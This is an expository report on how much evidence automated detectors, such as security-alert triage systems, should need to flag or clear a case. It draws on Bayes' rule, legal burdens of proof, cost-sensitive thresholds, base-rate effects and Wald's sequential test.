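# Burden of proof in automated detection: how much evidence it should take to flag or to clear

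## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

Automated detection is the use of software to pick out harmful activity from mostly ordinary activity. Banks run it on card payments, mail providers on incoming mail, and companies on the records of their own networks. In the simplest arrangement, the software either flags a case, treating it as harmful or suspect and passing it on for action or review, or clears it, treating it as benign and closing it. Courts face a similar choice, and lawyers have long argued about how strong the evidence must be for a given verdict and who should lose when the evidence falls short. The phrase "burden of proof" loosely covers both questions. A programmer who sets the score at which a detector raises an alarm also answers them, perhaps without realizing it.

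The working example comes from computer security. Many large organisations have a security operations center, a team of analysts who deal with the alerts that monitoring software produces. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert from a recorded set of network logs. It concerned a successful login to an employee's mail account, and the monitoring software rated its severity 3 out of 15. A search of the logs found seven successful logins to that account within three minutes, all from one address inside the company network, and no failed logins or logins from outside. Either a script using a stolen password or a mail program that keeps reconnecting could produce the repeated logins. A system doing triage, the first sorting of alerts, must close this alert or send it to an analyst.

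The claim is that clearing an alert should take more evidence than flagging it. The odd timing of the logins might be enough to escalate the alert, which was in fact benign, but closing it would take more than a lack of bad signs. Tsegai and colleagues make this a design rule in their triage system, AIDA, which may close an alert only on affirmative evidence that the activity is benign or after a sufficiently complete investigation. *REFINE* (2026) describes another triage system with an asymmetric rule. It closes as many benign alerts as it can, subject to a hard limit on how many high-risk alerts it may miss. That limit applies to an error rate over many alerts, whereas AIDA's rule applies to the evidence on each alert. A system could meet a limit on its error rate by flagging whole categories of alert without looking at any evidence, so even a strict limit does not guarantee a careful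 investigation of each case.

### Four outcomes and their rates

A detector can flag or clear an alert, and the alert can be harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented numbers below are for a detector that has sorted 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are harmful.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
| Cleared | 2 (misses) | 931 (correct clearances) | 933 |
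| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Reading down the columns gives two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector cleared, here 2 of 20, or 10%. Security papers usually call it the false-negative rate. The complement of the miss rate is recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector caught, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that the detector flagged, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

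Each row shows how reliable one verdict is. Of the 67 flags, 18 are correct, and this share, about 27%, is the detector's precision. Of the 933 clearances, 931 are correct, and this share, about 99.8%, is its negative predictive value.

It is easy to confuse a rate from a column with a rate from a row. This detector has a false-alarm rate of only 5%, meaning it flags 5% of benign alerts, yet 73% of its flags are false alarms. An analyst who works through the flags sees the 73%. Both rates are correct because benign alerts outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so the 5% of benign alerts that the detector flags outnumber the harmful ones, even though it flags nearly all of those.

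The 99.8% reliability of the clearances should likewise be compared with a baseline of 98%, the share of alerts that are benign. A program that closed all 1,000 alerts unread would correctly close 98% of them but miss every attack, so the 99.8% means little without the miss rate. Tsegai and colleagues make the same point about workload, which they measure as the share of all alerts that reach an analyst (6.7% in the table), because a system that dismisses everything has a workload of zero.

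### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far a piece of evidence should shift a verdict is a question with an exact answer, provided that someone can supply the numbers. The answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of harm are the probability that a case is harmful divided by the probability that it is benign. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a case is harmful before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the case is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is benign. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of harm, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the evidence looks striking.

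The output of the detector in the table can itself be treated as evidence. Before the detector runs, the odds that an alert is harmful are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector flags 90% of harmful alerts and 5% of benign ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 49, or a probability of 18/67 (27%), which equals the detector's precision. The detector clears 10% of harmful alerts and 95% of benign ones, so a clearance has a likelihood ratio of about 0.105. A clearance therefore lowers the odds of harm to 2 to 931, which is the same as multiplying the odds that the alert is benign by 9.5.

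Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds left by the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* introduces the method with a murder trial in which the evidence conflicts. Crime-scene traces genetically match the accused, Alice, and a witness saw her run away, but a man says he was with her all day. In odds form, the genetic match contributes a ratio above 1 and the alibi a ratio below 1, and their product shows which outweighs the other. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other among harmful cases and also among benign ones. The seven logins are not independent, because a mail program or a script that has reconnected once will probably do so again. The seventh login therefore adds very little to the sixth, and anyone who multiplied seven separate ratios would end up far too confident.

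The formula also separates disagreements about the prior odds from disagreements about the likelihood ratio. If one analyst thinks attacks on mail accounts are common and another thinks they are almost unheard of, they will start from different prior odds, but they can still agree on the likelihood ratio of a particular log entry.

### Standard, burden, presumption and default

Turning a probability into a verdict requires a rule, and the law has separate names for several kinds of rule that people do not distinguish in ordinary speech.

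A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be to support a given verdict. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that their claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The security equivalent would be a rule that a program may close an alert only when the probability of harm is below 1%.

The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence does not meet the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) defines it as the question of which party loses when the evidence is closely balanced. In that case, the parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan that his Maryland school district had drawn up for him. An administrative law judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden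 to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually returned the burden to the party seeking relief, which in this case meant the parents. A triage system has no parties, so the burden falls on one of its two verdicts, flagging or clearing. If every alert that the program cannot confidently close goes to an analyst, the burden of persuasion is on clearing.

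The burden of proof does not always matter as much as it did in the Schaffer case. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, moving the burden changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and the U.S. Supreme Court observed that very few cases are like that. Under a demanding standard, moving it changes many more results. Suppose an alert has a 20% probability of being harmful. If the burden is on clearing, which requires 99% certainty that the activity is benign, the system must flag the alert. If the burden is on flagging, which requires 99% certainty of harm, the system must clear the same alert on the same evidence. So a person who says that clearing should take more evidence may be asking for a higher standard, a different allocation of the burden, or both.

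The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. It need not fall on the side that bears the burden of persuasion. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary from an American textbook on evidence, explains that in some jurisdictions a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove self-defence. A company could handle its alerts the same way. An administrator whose account triggered an alert would have to produce the work order for the maintenance he was doing, and the analyst would then have to show that the activity went beyond the order before treating it as an attack. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses "burden of proof" for the duty of presenting evidence and separates it from the required level of confidence, though it describes the line between the two as blurry. In this report, "burden of proof" means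 the rule about which side loses, and the narrower terms appear where the difference matters.

A presumption lets proof of one fact stand in for proof of another until someone produces evidence against the second. For example, a court may presume that a letter arrived once it has proof that someone mailed it. In civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party against whom a presumption runs to produce evidence to rebut it, but does not shift the burden of persuasion. A triage system might use a similar presumption for the scans many companies run on their own networks, which look like an attacker's reconnaissance. It might presume that scans from the machine approved to run them are benign. An analyst could then reopen the question with evidence that someone had broken into that machine, and the burden of persuasion would remain with the side that had it before the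 presumption applied.

The default verdict is the one that stands when the evidence doesn't settle the question. For some years the US Department of Labor applied the "true doubt" rule to claims for certain work-related benefits, such as those for miners with black lung disease. As O'Connor described it in her opinion for the Supreme Court in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the benefits claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced, so the default was to pay. The Court rejected the rule. In a detector, the default often applies because a log server does not respond or the program uses up its allowed searches. The default is to flag if the alert then goes to an analyst, and to clear if it expires after a day without action. Alerts can expire this way even in a system whose written policy is strict about clearing, and many will then close without anyone having applied the policy to them.

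### Four senses of "more evidence"

The last term to define is "more". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes three properties that bear on how courts weigh evidence: probative value, sufficiency and degree of completeness. For detectors, "more" has four senses worth separating, and the first three correspond roughly to sufficiency, probative value and completeness.

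1. A higher final probability. Clearing takes more evidence in this sense if the system must be surer that a case is benign before clearing it than it must be that a case is harmful before flagging it.
2. A larger move away from the prior. Here the measure is the likelihood ratio: how far the evidence has to push the odds from where they began.
3. More searches or observations. This is the sheer amount of looking, whatever the looking turns up. John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its "weight", as opposed to the balance of evidence for and against.
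4. A different kind of evidence. Clearing might require affirmative benign evidence, which explains the activity as legitimate (a work order, a confirmation from the account's owner), as opposed to a mere failure to find signs of harm.

When harm is rare, clearing an alert can take more evidence in the first sense than flagging it, but less in the second. Suppose a system flags any alert whose probability of harm is 1% or more and clears the rest. The 1% is the threshold, the probability at which the better verdict changes, and where it should be set depends on how bad each kind of error is. In terms of final probability, clearing requires more than 99% certainty that the activity is benign, while flagging requires only a 1% probability of harm. Now suppose one alert in a thousand is harmful. Before any investigation, an alert has a 0.1% probability of harm, well below the threshold, so the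 system can clear it without any evidence. To flag it, the system needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10, enough to raise the odds of harm from 1:999 to 1:99.

The second comparison reverses under a different prior, even though the system's rule stays the same. If one alert in twenty is harmful, every alert starts above the threshold. Flagging then takes no further evidence, and clearing takes enough to cut the odds of harm by a factor of about 5. The detector in the earlier table behaves like the first of these two cases. Its clearances are right 99.8% of the time and its flags 27% of the time, although a flag shifts the odds by a factor of 18 and a clearance by a factor of only 9.5.

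The third sense, the amount of searching, is separate from the other two. An analyst might run ten searches, five of which each double the odds of harm and five of which each halve them, leaving the odds where they started. Another analyst might find the name of a known attack tool in the alert itself, and that single observation could shift the odds a thousandfold. A policy that required ten searches before clearing and one before flagging would be strict about clearing in the third sense, but it would not guarantee any particular probability at the end. Such a policy still has some merit, because a probability based on one search is more likely to change with the next search than a probability based on ten.

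As for the fourth sense, affirmative evidence can be weak. Suppose again that the odds of harm are 1 to 49, and that a work order covers the time of the activity. If such orders exist for 60% of benign alerts and 20% of harmful ones (an attacker may happen, or choose, to act during maintenance), the likelihood ratio is one third and the probability of harm falls from 2% to about 0.7%. Now suppose instead that a search finds signs of harm in 95% of harmful cases and never in benign ones. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The empty search leaves less doubt, even though only the work order is affirmative evidence. A rule that accepted only explanations would therefore clear the alert with the work order and flag the one with the empty search, which is less likely to be harmful. Tsegai and colleagues avoid that result, at least in principle, by accepting a sufficiently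 complete investigation in place of an explanation. They also require concrete evidence of malicious activity before a flag, so their rule restricts the kind of evidence that counts both for flagging and for clearing.

### The premises, and what weighs against them

People who defend a stricter rule for clearing tend to rely on four premises, all of which need testing.

- Harmlessness is harder to establish than harm, since one clear sign may be enough to prove an attack and no single search rules every attack out.
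- A miss costs more than a false alarm, and Tsegai and colleagues tell their system in its instructions that it costs substantially more.
- Clearing ends review while flagging starts it, so that an analyst may still correct a false alarm but may never see a miss.
- Attackers can fake innocence, by making their activity leave the traces that ordinary work leaves.

The considerations on the other side are practical ones for the most part.

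- Harmful activity is rare: by the account of Tsegai and colleagues, analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises.
- Reviewers are few, and according to *REFINE* alerts already arrive in volumes far beyond what people can triage, so every additional flag competes for attention with the flags that matter.
- Flags can hurt people, as when a bank freezes a customer's account or a university accuses a student of cheating, and some of that harm remains after a reviewer has reversed the verdict.

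## How error costs and base rates set the threshold

Deciding whether to flag or clear an alert means weighing the harm a missed attack would do against how rare attacks are. The method in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is to calculate how much harm each verdict would do on average and choose the one that would do less.

Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, given all the evidence so far, and suppose for the moment that correct verdicts cost nothing. Clearing the case does damage only if it is harmful, so clearing has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging it does damage only if it is benign, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Flagging is the cheaper verdict when

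p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors cost the same, it is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 10%. In odds form, the rule is to flag when the odds of harm exceed C(false alarm) / C(miss). The base rate affects p rather than the threshold, so it changes how much evidence it takes to move p above the threshold or back below it.

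### From jury verdicts to machine learning

John Kaplan, a law professor, applied this rule to juries in "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", a 1968 article in the Stanford Law Review. He wrote Di for the disutility of convicting an innocent person, Dg for the disutility of acquitting a guilty one, and P for the probability of guilt. The jury should convict only if P × Dg exceeds (1 − P) × Di. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, Kaplan also argued that several features of the criminal justice system make sense if verdicts follow this calculation. Jurors who follow the rule still have to estimate P as truthfully as they can, and the disutilities matter only because some uncertainty remains after they have done so. This is a response to a rival view, also in the notes, that jurors should aim at the truth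 and ignore utility.

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. In security triage, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The same formula can therefore account for both a criminal court's reluctance to convict and a security team's reluctance to clear.

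The number of errors of each kind that a court makes depends on the evidence as well as the cost ratio, so Blackstone's ratio doesn't predict those numbers, though it is sometimes read that way. Suppose a court uses a 91% threshold, which follows from a cost ratio of ten to one. If 100 defendants each have an 80% probability of guilt, the court acquits them all, so about 80 guilty people go free and no innocent person is convicted. If each defendant's probability is 95%, the court convicts them all, including about five who are innocent, and no guilty person goes free.

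The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, fits the formula if the two errors are equally bad. Justice Harlan said roughly this about private suits for money in a 1970 Supreme Court case, *In re Winship*, and contrasted them with criminal trials. High stakes alone don't justify the stricter criminal standard, though lawyers often cite them. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. Similarly, a server's importance to a company justifies a lower threshold for flagging only if it raises the cost of a miss by a larger factor than the cost of a false alarm.

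Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that even if mathematical methods made verdicts more accurate, they would conflict too much with other values for courts to use them generally. His objection has less force against triage software, because the software often gives each alert a numerical score anyway, and someone has to choose the score at which it acts.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the rule for computer classifiers. His version lets correct verdicts have costs too, so C(false alarm) is the extra cost of flagging a benign case rather than clearing it, and C(miss) is the extra cost of clearing a harmful case rather than flagging it. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment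 earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. It will refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate, which Elkan regards as rational.

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticizes the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan applications. The table puts the cost of refusing a bad borrower at zero and a good one at one, but the two entries should be equal because a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases. The table's compilers counted a lost profit as a cost without measuring every entry from the same starting point. Security teams can make a similar mistake if they forget that an analyst's time costs the same on a real attack as on a false alarm.

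Programmers may also keep a default threshold instead of choosing one. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, the library's two-class models switch from one class to the other at a probability of 50% by default, which is most likely not optimal for the task at hand. A 50% threshold treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

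Elkan shows that with two verdicts and two possible states of the world, the four costs reduce to a single threshold for choosing a verdict, the probability of harm above which an alert should be flagged. A manager who requires 99.8% confidence that an alert is benign before anyone clears it is therefore also requiring that every alert with more than a 0.2% probability of harm be flagged. A high bar for clearing and a low bar for flagging are the same rule, so no one can consistently accept one and reject the other. A team that wants a high bar for both verdicts needs a third outcome for cases that meet neither.

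### The same threshold at two stages

Suppose that an analyst's review costs $20 and always stops an attack, and that an attack nobody stops costs $10,000. Flagging costs $20 whether the alert is harmful or benign. A false alarm therefore costs $20 more than a correct clearance, and a miss costs $9,980 more than a correct flag, or 499 times as much. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 9,980), or 0.2%.

The evidence needed to reach that threshold depends on the prior:

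required likelihood ratio = (C(false alarm) / C(miss)) × prior odds that the case is benign

A system should flag if the likelihood ratio of the evidence is above this value and clear if it is below. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio test. Kaplow (2024) traces it to a 1933 paper by Neyman and Pearson and notes that it is much more familiar in medicine, government and business than in law.

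A company can apply the rule both to raw activity, which is everything on its network before any detection software has run, and to alerts, which are the events the software has picked out. Suppose that one in 10,000 raw events is harmful, and that 18% of alerts are.

| | Raw activity | Alert that has fired |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of harm | 0.01% | 18% |
| Prior odds of harm | 1 to 9,999 | 18 to 82 |
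| Verdict without more evidence | Clear | Flag |
| Evidence needed to change it | About 20 times likelier if harmful | About 110 times likelier if benign |

The costs and the threshold are the same in both columns, but the alert has moved the burden from flagging to clearing. To raise the probability of harm from 0.01% to 18%, an alert must be about 2,200 times as likely to fire on a harmful event as on a benign one. A likelihood ratio of 20 would have been enough to cross the threshold, so the evidence for clearing has to offset the remaining factor of about 110. If "more evidence" means a larger move away from the prior, clearing therefore takes more evidence than flagging for these alerts but not for raw activity.

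A factor of 110 is hard to reach. The search described earlier misses only 5% of attacks, so an empty result supplies a factor of 20. Two empty results would supply a factor of 400 if the searches were independent, but one empty result plus a weak explanation might not reach 110.

The evidence required depends on how much a miss costs relative to a false alarm, a ratio few companies know precisely. If a miss costs 99 times as much, flagging raw activity takes a likelihood ratio of about 100, and clearing an alert takes evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of about 22. If a miss costs 4,999 times as much, the figures are about 2 and 1,100. A company can still be badly wrong about its costs and put the burden on the right verdict, because raw activity starts below the threshold unless a miss costs more than 9,999 times as much as a false alarm, and the alert starts above it unless a miss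 costs less than about 4.6 times as much.

An error in the prior matters more. The 18% is an average, and detection rules differ greatly in how often they fire on harmless events. For the low-severity alert about repeated mail logins, the prior might be well below 18%. If it were 2%, clearing the alert would take evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of about 10. If it were 0.1%, the alert would start below the threshold for clearing, and a system could clear it without searching.

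A mistaken prior can also enter through the training data. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a classifier's output when it was trained at one base rate and runs at another. The correction amounts to multiplying the output odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. Suppose a programmer trains a model on a sample that is half harmful and half benign, a common practice when harmful examples are scarce, and the model gives an event a 90% probability of harm. In raw activity, where one event in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.09%, which is below the threshold. The correction assumes that the model's probabilities were right for the sample it learned from. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a common kind of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends choosing their cut-off by testing on data.

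### Rare attacks and the base-rate argument

The best-known argument about priors in computer security is in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each affects about 10 records, so the prior probability that a record belongs to an intrusion is about 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

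Axelsson then calculated what share of alarms would be real. A detector that flags every intrusive record and one in 100,000 benign records produces about 20 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, so 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusive records, the share falls to 58%. If it detects every intrusive record but its false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, the share is about 2%. If each group of 10 records is treated as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and a detector with the same false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones.

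Detecting the remaining 30% of intrusions therefore raises the share of alarms that are real by only eight percentage points, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 100 raises it from 2% to 66%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) relays the advice to measure false alarms against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of false alarms possible. On that measure, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in Axelsson's installation means 50 false alarms for every attack.

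The share of clearances that are correct barely distinguishes a good detector from a useless one here. It is even less informative than it was for the detector that sorted 1,000 alerts, because attacks are so much rarer. Axelsson calculated the probability that a record without an alarm is benign and found it close to 1 whatever the detection rate. If a detector never raises an alarm, 99.998% of the records it clears are benign, and if it catches 70% of intrusive records, the figure is about 99.9994%. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in these figures, and there is none for someone judging a single record that raised no alarm.

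Axelsson's standard for a tolerable detector is far stricter than the cost formula's. If a miss costs 499 times as much as a false alarm, alarms are worth raising even when only 1 in 500 (0.2%) is right, so the detector whose alarms are right 2% of the time passes. Axelsson set the minimum at 50%, and he thought even that was generous. No one had yet run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most people would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. The two standards differ because they make different assumptions about what a false alarm costs. The $20 in the running example assumes that analysts read the five-hundredth alert as carefully as the first.

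### What a flag costs

A miss plausibly costs more than a false alarm when a miss means a breach and a false alarm means a few minutes of reading. How much more depends on the review. Suppose analysts recognize only 80% of the attacks they review and mistakenly act on 2% of benign alerts, each time taking a machine off the network at a cost of $2,000. Flagging a benign alert then costs $20 for the review plus an average of $40 for the mistakes, or $60. Flagging a harmful alert saves an average of 80% of $10,000, less the $20 review, or $7,980. The threshold for flagging therefore rises from 0.2% to about 0.75%. If the analysts recognized no attacks, flagging would only add expense, however costly a breach might be. When the flagged party is a person, the flag itself may also do harm before anyone reviews it.

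Limited capacity can matter much more than inaccuracy. Suppose a company's alerts for a month fall into four groups:

| Group | Alerts | Probability of harm | Harmful alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 18% | 18 |
| B | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| C | 1,500 | 0.5% | 7.5 |
| D | 8,000 | 0.05% | 4 |

A threshold of 0.2% flags groups A, B and C, for 2,000 alerts in total. Suppose the analysts have time to review 300, and the rest expire unread. If they take the alerts in order of arrival, they review 15% of them and find about 5 of the 33.5 harmful ones. If they review all of group A and half of group B, they find 22. In this company, the system that requires strong evidence to clear an alert stops fewer than a quarter as many attacks as one that clears group C and part of group B without review.

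The cost formula still works here if it uses the right price for a flag. When the analysts are already working through group B, one more flag replaces a group B review, which had a 2% chance of preventing a $10,000 loss and so was worth $200. The flag's true price, which economists call its shadow price, is therefore that $200, not the $20 in analyst wages. At that price, the threshold is $200 / $10,000, or 2%, and a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm instead of 499 times.

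A company could avoid some of this by ranking its flagged alerts so that analysts see the likeliest attacks first. Reviews of group C would then no longer displace reviews of group A, but group C's alerts would expire unreviewed, which amounts to clearing them. Hiring more analysts is a more direct remedy. If one more review is worth $200 and costs $20, the company should keep hiring until the next review is worth no more than it costs, which happens when the probability of harm falls to 0.2%. A company that insists on a 0.2% threshold but won't pay for the reviews is acting as if breaches cost less than it claims.

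More flags can also make each review worse. Axelsson mentions security lore, which he dates to 1948, that a burglar should tamper with an alarm system during normal operations, because staff used to false alarms are likely to be lax. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* sets out the dilemma for a company with few hackers among its users. Acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals as an alternative to either extreme.

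The error costs also include the effect of the premise that clearing ends review while flagging starts it. This finality raises the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. Anyone who has already included it in the two costs would count it twice by also using it as a separate reason to lower the threshold.

Decisions can also be more or less final. Suppose an attacker whose first alert is cleared has a 60% chance of setting off another that analysts catch in time. If the first alert is harmful, clearing it then has an expected cost of 40% of $10,000, so the threshold is $20 / $4,000, or 0.5%. The 60% would be too optimistic if the system cleared later alerts for the same mistaken reason as the first. A flag starts a review only if someone gets to it. In the company with four groups of alerts, most flags in group C would go unreviewed, making them as final as clearances. If the software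 automatically locks every account it flags, a flag has consequences before any review begins.

### When the threshold changes behaviour

All of these calculations assume that the standard of proof doesn't affect how much harmful and benign activity occurs. Kaplow's main argument in *Burden of Proof* is that courts should not assume this, because people who expect a different standard will behave differently. A lower standard for liability deters some harmful acts by making them riskier to commit. It also discourages some useful activity, because courts become more likely to punish harmless acts by mistake. In Kaplow's view, the best standard balances these two effects.

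He illustrates the balance with numbers. Suppose a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. The change will deter only people for whom the act is worth between 100 and 110. If each act does 300 of harm to others and is worth about 105 to the person committing it, society gains about 195 from each one deterred. Suppose the change also raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12. Society then loses about 11 from each harmless act the change chills. If the change deters 50 harmful acts and chills 400 harmless ones, the gain is 9,750, the loss is 4,400, and the lower standard is better. If it deters only 10 harmful acts, the gain is 1,950, which is less than the loss, and the standard should go up. The calculation does not use the probability that the person in court is guilty.

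A legal system that deterred every harmful act would have zero precision, because none of its findings of liability could be correct. A higher standard of proof can also lead courts to punish more innocent people. If investigations start only after someone has been harmed, the resulting loss of deterrence leads to more harm, more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* also separates accuracy from incentives, but its conclusion is more favorable to existing law. It concludes that the common-law standard does not minimize expected error but may well give people the strongest incentives to behave well.

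The objection could apply to a company that monitors its own staff. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* explicitly covers private decisions such as promoting and firing employees. An administrator who has to explain himself every time he runs a maintenance script may stop automating his work, or do it on a machine that the company doesn't monitor. A count of false alarms would not include that loss, because scripts that are never run, or that run on unmonitored machines, don't trigger alarms.

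Kaplow supplies the best reply himself, in a part of the article about decisions that regulate future conduct. His examples include driving licences, drug approvals and mergers, and he compares them all to medical treatment. Here the authority either permits an act or prevents it, and the main effect of its decision is on that act. At the best threshold, the benefit of preventing a few more harmful acts equals the cost of preventing a few more benign ones:

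harmful acts at the threshold × net gain from preventing each = benign acts at the threshold × cost of preventing each

Dividing both sides shows that the odds of harm at the threshold equal the cost of stopping a benign act divided by the gain from stopping a harmful one. This is the section's opening formula with base rates and error costs restored. Kaplow calls base rates highly consequential for such decisions and thinks it would be unimaginable for doctors to ignore them when interpreting a test. The costs matter just as much. For example, an examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before licensing him to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence.

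Many decisions both prevent harm directly and deter it. Taking away a drunk driver's licence keeps him off the road and also discourages others from drinking and driving. In such cases, Kaplow adds the two sets of benefits and the two sets of costs, so the best threshold is a weighted average of the two calculations. Triage of suspicious logins is mostly preventive, because the immediate question is whether to let a session continue, and an intruder using a stolen password from another country has little to fear from a flag beyond losing access. A university that accuses students of cheating is closer to a court, because it hopes the prospect of an accusation will deter other students.

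Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), reject Kaplow's proposal even for courts, arguing that no one could gather the information it requires. Trespass, for instance, covers a stroll across a field, a couple parked on a secluded lane, and the dumping of toxic waste, each with different harms and benefits. Lawmakers would have to estimate these for every kind of conduct, and again as people adjusted to the new standards. Kaplow admits that the information requirements are daunting, but he thinks courts would need much the same information to apply the more-likely-than-not standard properly. Allen and Stein reply that courts apply it by comparing the two sides' stories and choosing the more plausible one, not by calculating probabilities.

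They also accuse Kaplow of neglecting priors, but their medical example contains an error. They suppose that 99 of every 100 patients who score above a certain level have a disease, then calculate that a patient with such a score has only a 9% chance of having it. That result would follow if the test instead flagged 1% of healthy people and the disease affected one person in 1,000. They have confused the share of flags that are wrong with the share of healthy people flagged. Their general point about priors is right for diagnosis, where Kaplow agrees with it, but it does not answer his argument about deterrence.

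The objection about information is stronger, and it applies to companies too. A security team can count its alerts and estimate what share of them are harmful. It is much harder to learn how many attackers its rules have discouraged or how many useful scripts its administrators never wrote. Allen and Stein also point out that the law of negligence, contract and crime already weighs harm against benefit when it defines what people may do, so the burden of proof only has to settle how sure a court must be about what someone did. A company can likewise deal with much of the chilling effect in its rules about permitted activity, by explicitly allowing maintenance scripts, and set the threshold for the remaining alerts from their error costs and base rates.

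## Two thresholds and the undecided verdict

With only two verdicts, requiring more evidence for one means requiring less for the other. A third outcome, undecided, lets a company set the two requirements separately. Suppose its software clears an alert when the probability of harm is below 0.2%, takes the affected machine off the network when it is above 99%, and leaves everything in between undecided, for more searches or for an analyst. Analysts now review undecided alerts instead of flagged ones, and a flag leads straight to action. Both verdicts need strong evidence, and the company can require more for either one without changing the requirement for the other, but more alerts will then be undecided.

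### Wald's test

The standard method for setting two thresholds, the sequential probability ratio test, came out of a problem in naval gunnery. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how the US Navy compared two projectile designs during the Second World War by firing them in pairs. In a typical plan, the Navy might fire 1,000 pairs and declare a design superior if it won more than 53% of them, with no winner between 47% and 53%. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds, so the rest would be wasted. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, analysts at the government's Statistical Research Group, could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose solution appears in Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

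For a detector, let α be the false-alarm rate the company will tolerate and β the miss rate. After each observation, the system multiplies together the likelihood ratios of everything it has seen so far. It then does one of three things:

- flags the case if the accumulated ratio has reached (1 − β) / α
- clears the case if the ratio has fallen to β / (1 − α)
- otherwise makes another observation

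Both thresholds follow from the definition of a likelihood ratio. If the system always flags at a ratio of exactly A, a flag is A times as probable for a harmful case as for a benign one. The system flags harmful cases with probability 1 − β and benign cases with probability α, so A equals (1 − β) / α. The same reasoning about clearances gives the lower threshold.

With α at 5% and β at 0.1%, the upper bar is about 20 and the lower bar about 1/950. Likelihood ratios multiply, so a fair comparison of the distances to the two bars uses a logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up. The distance is ln 20, about 3.0, to the upper bar and ln 950, about 6.9, to the lower bar. Clearing therefore takes about 2.3 times as much evidence as flagging. This asymmetry comes entirely from the difference between the two error rates. If the company tolerated a 5% rate for each error, the bars would be 19 and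 1/19, and flagging and clearing would take equal amounts of evidence.

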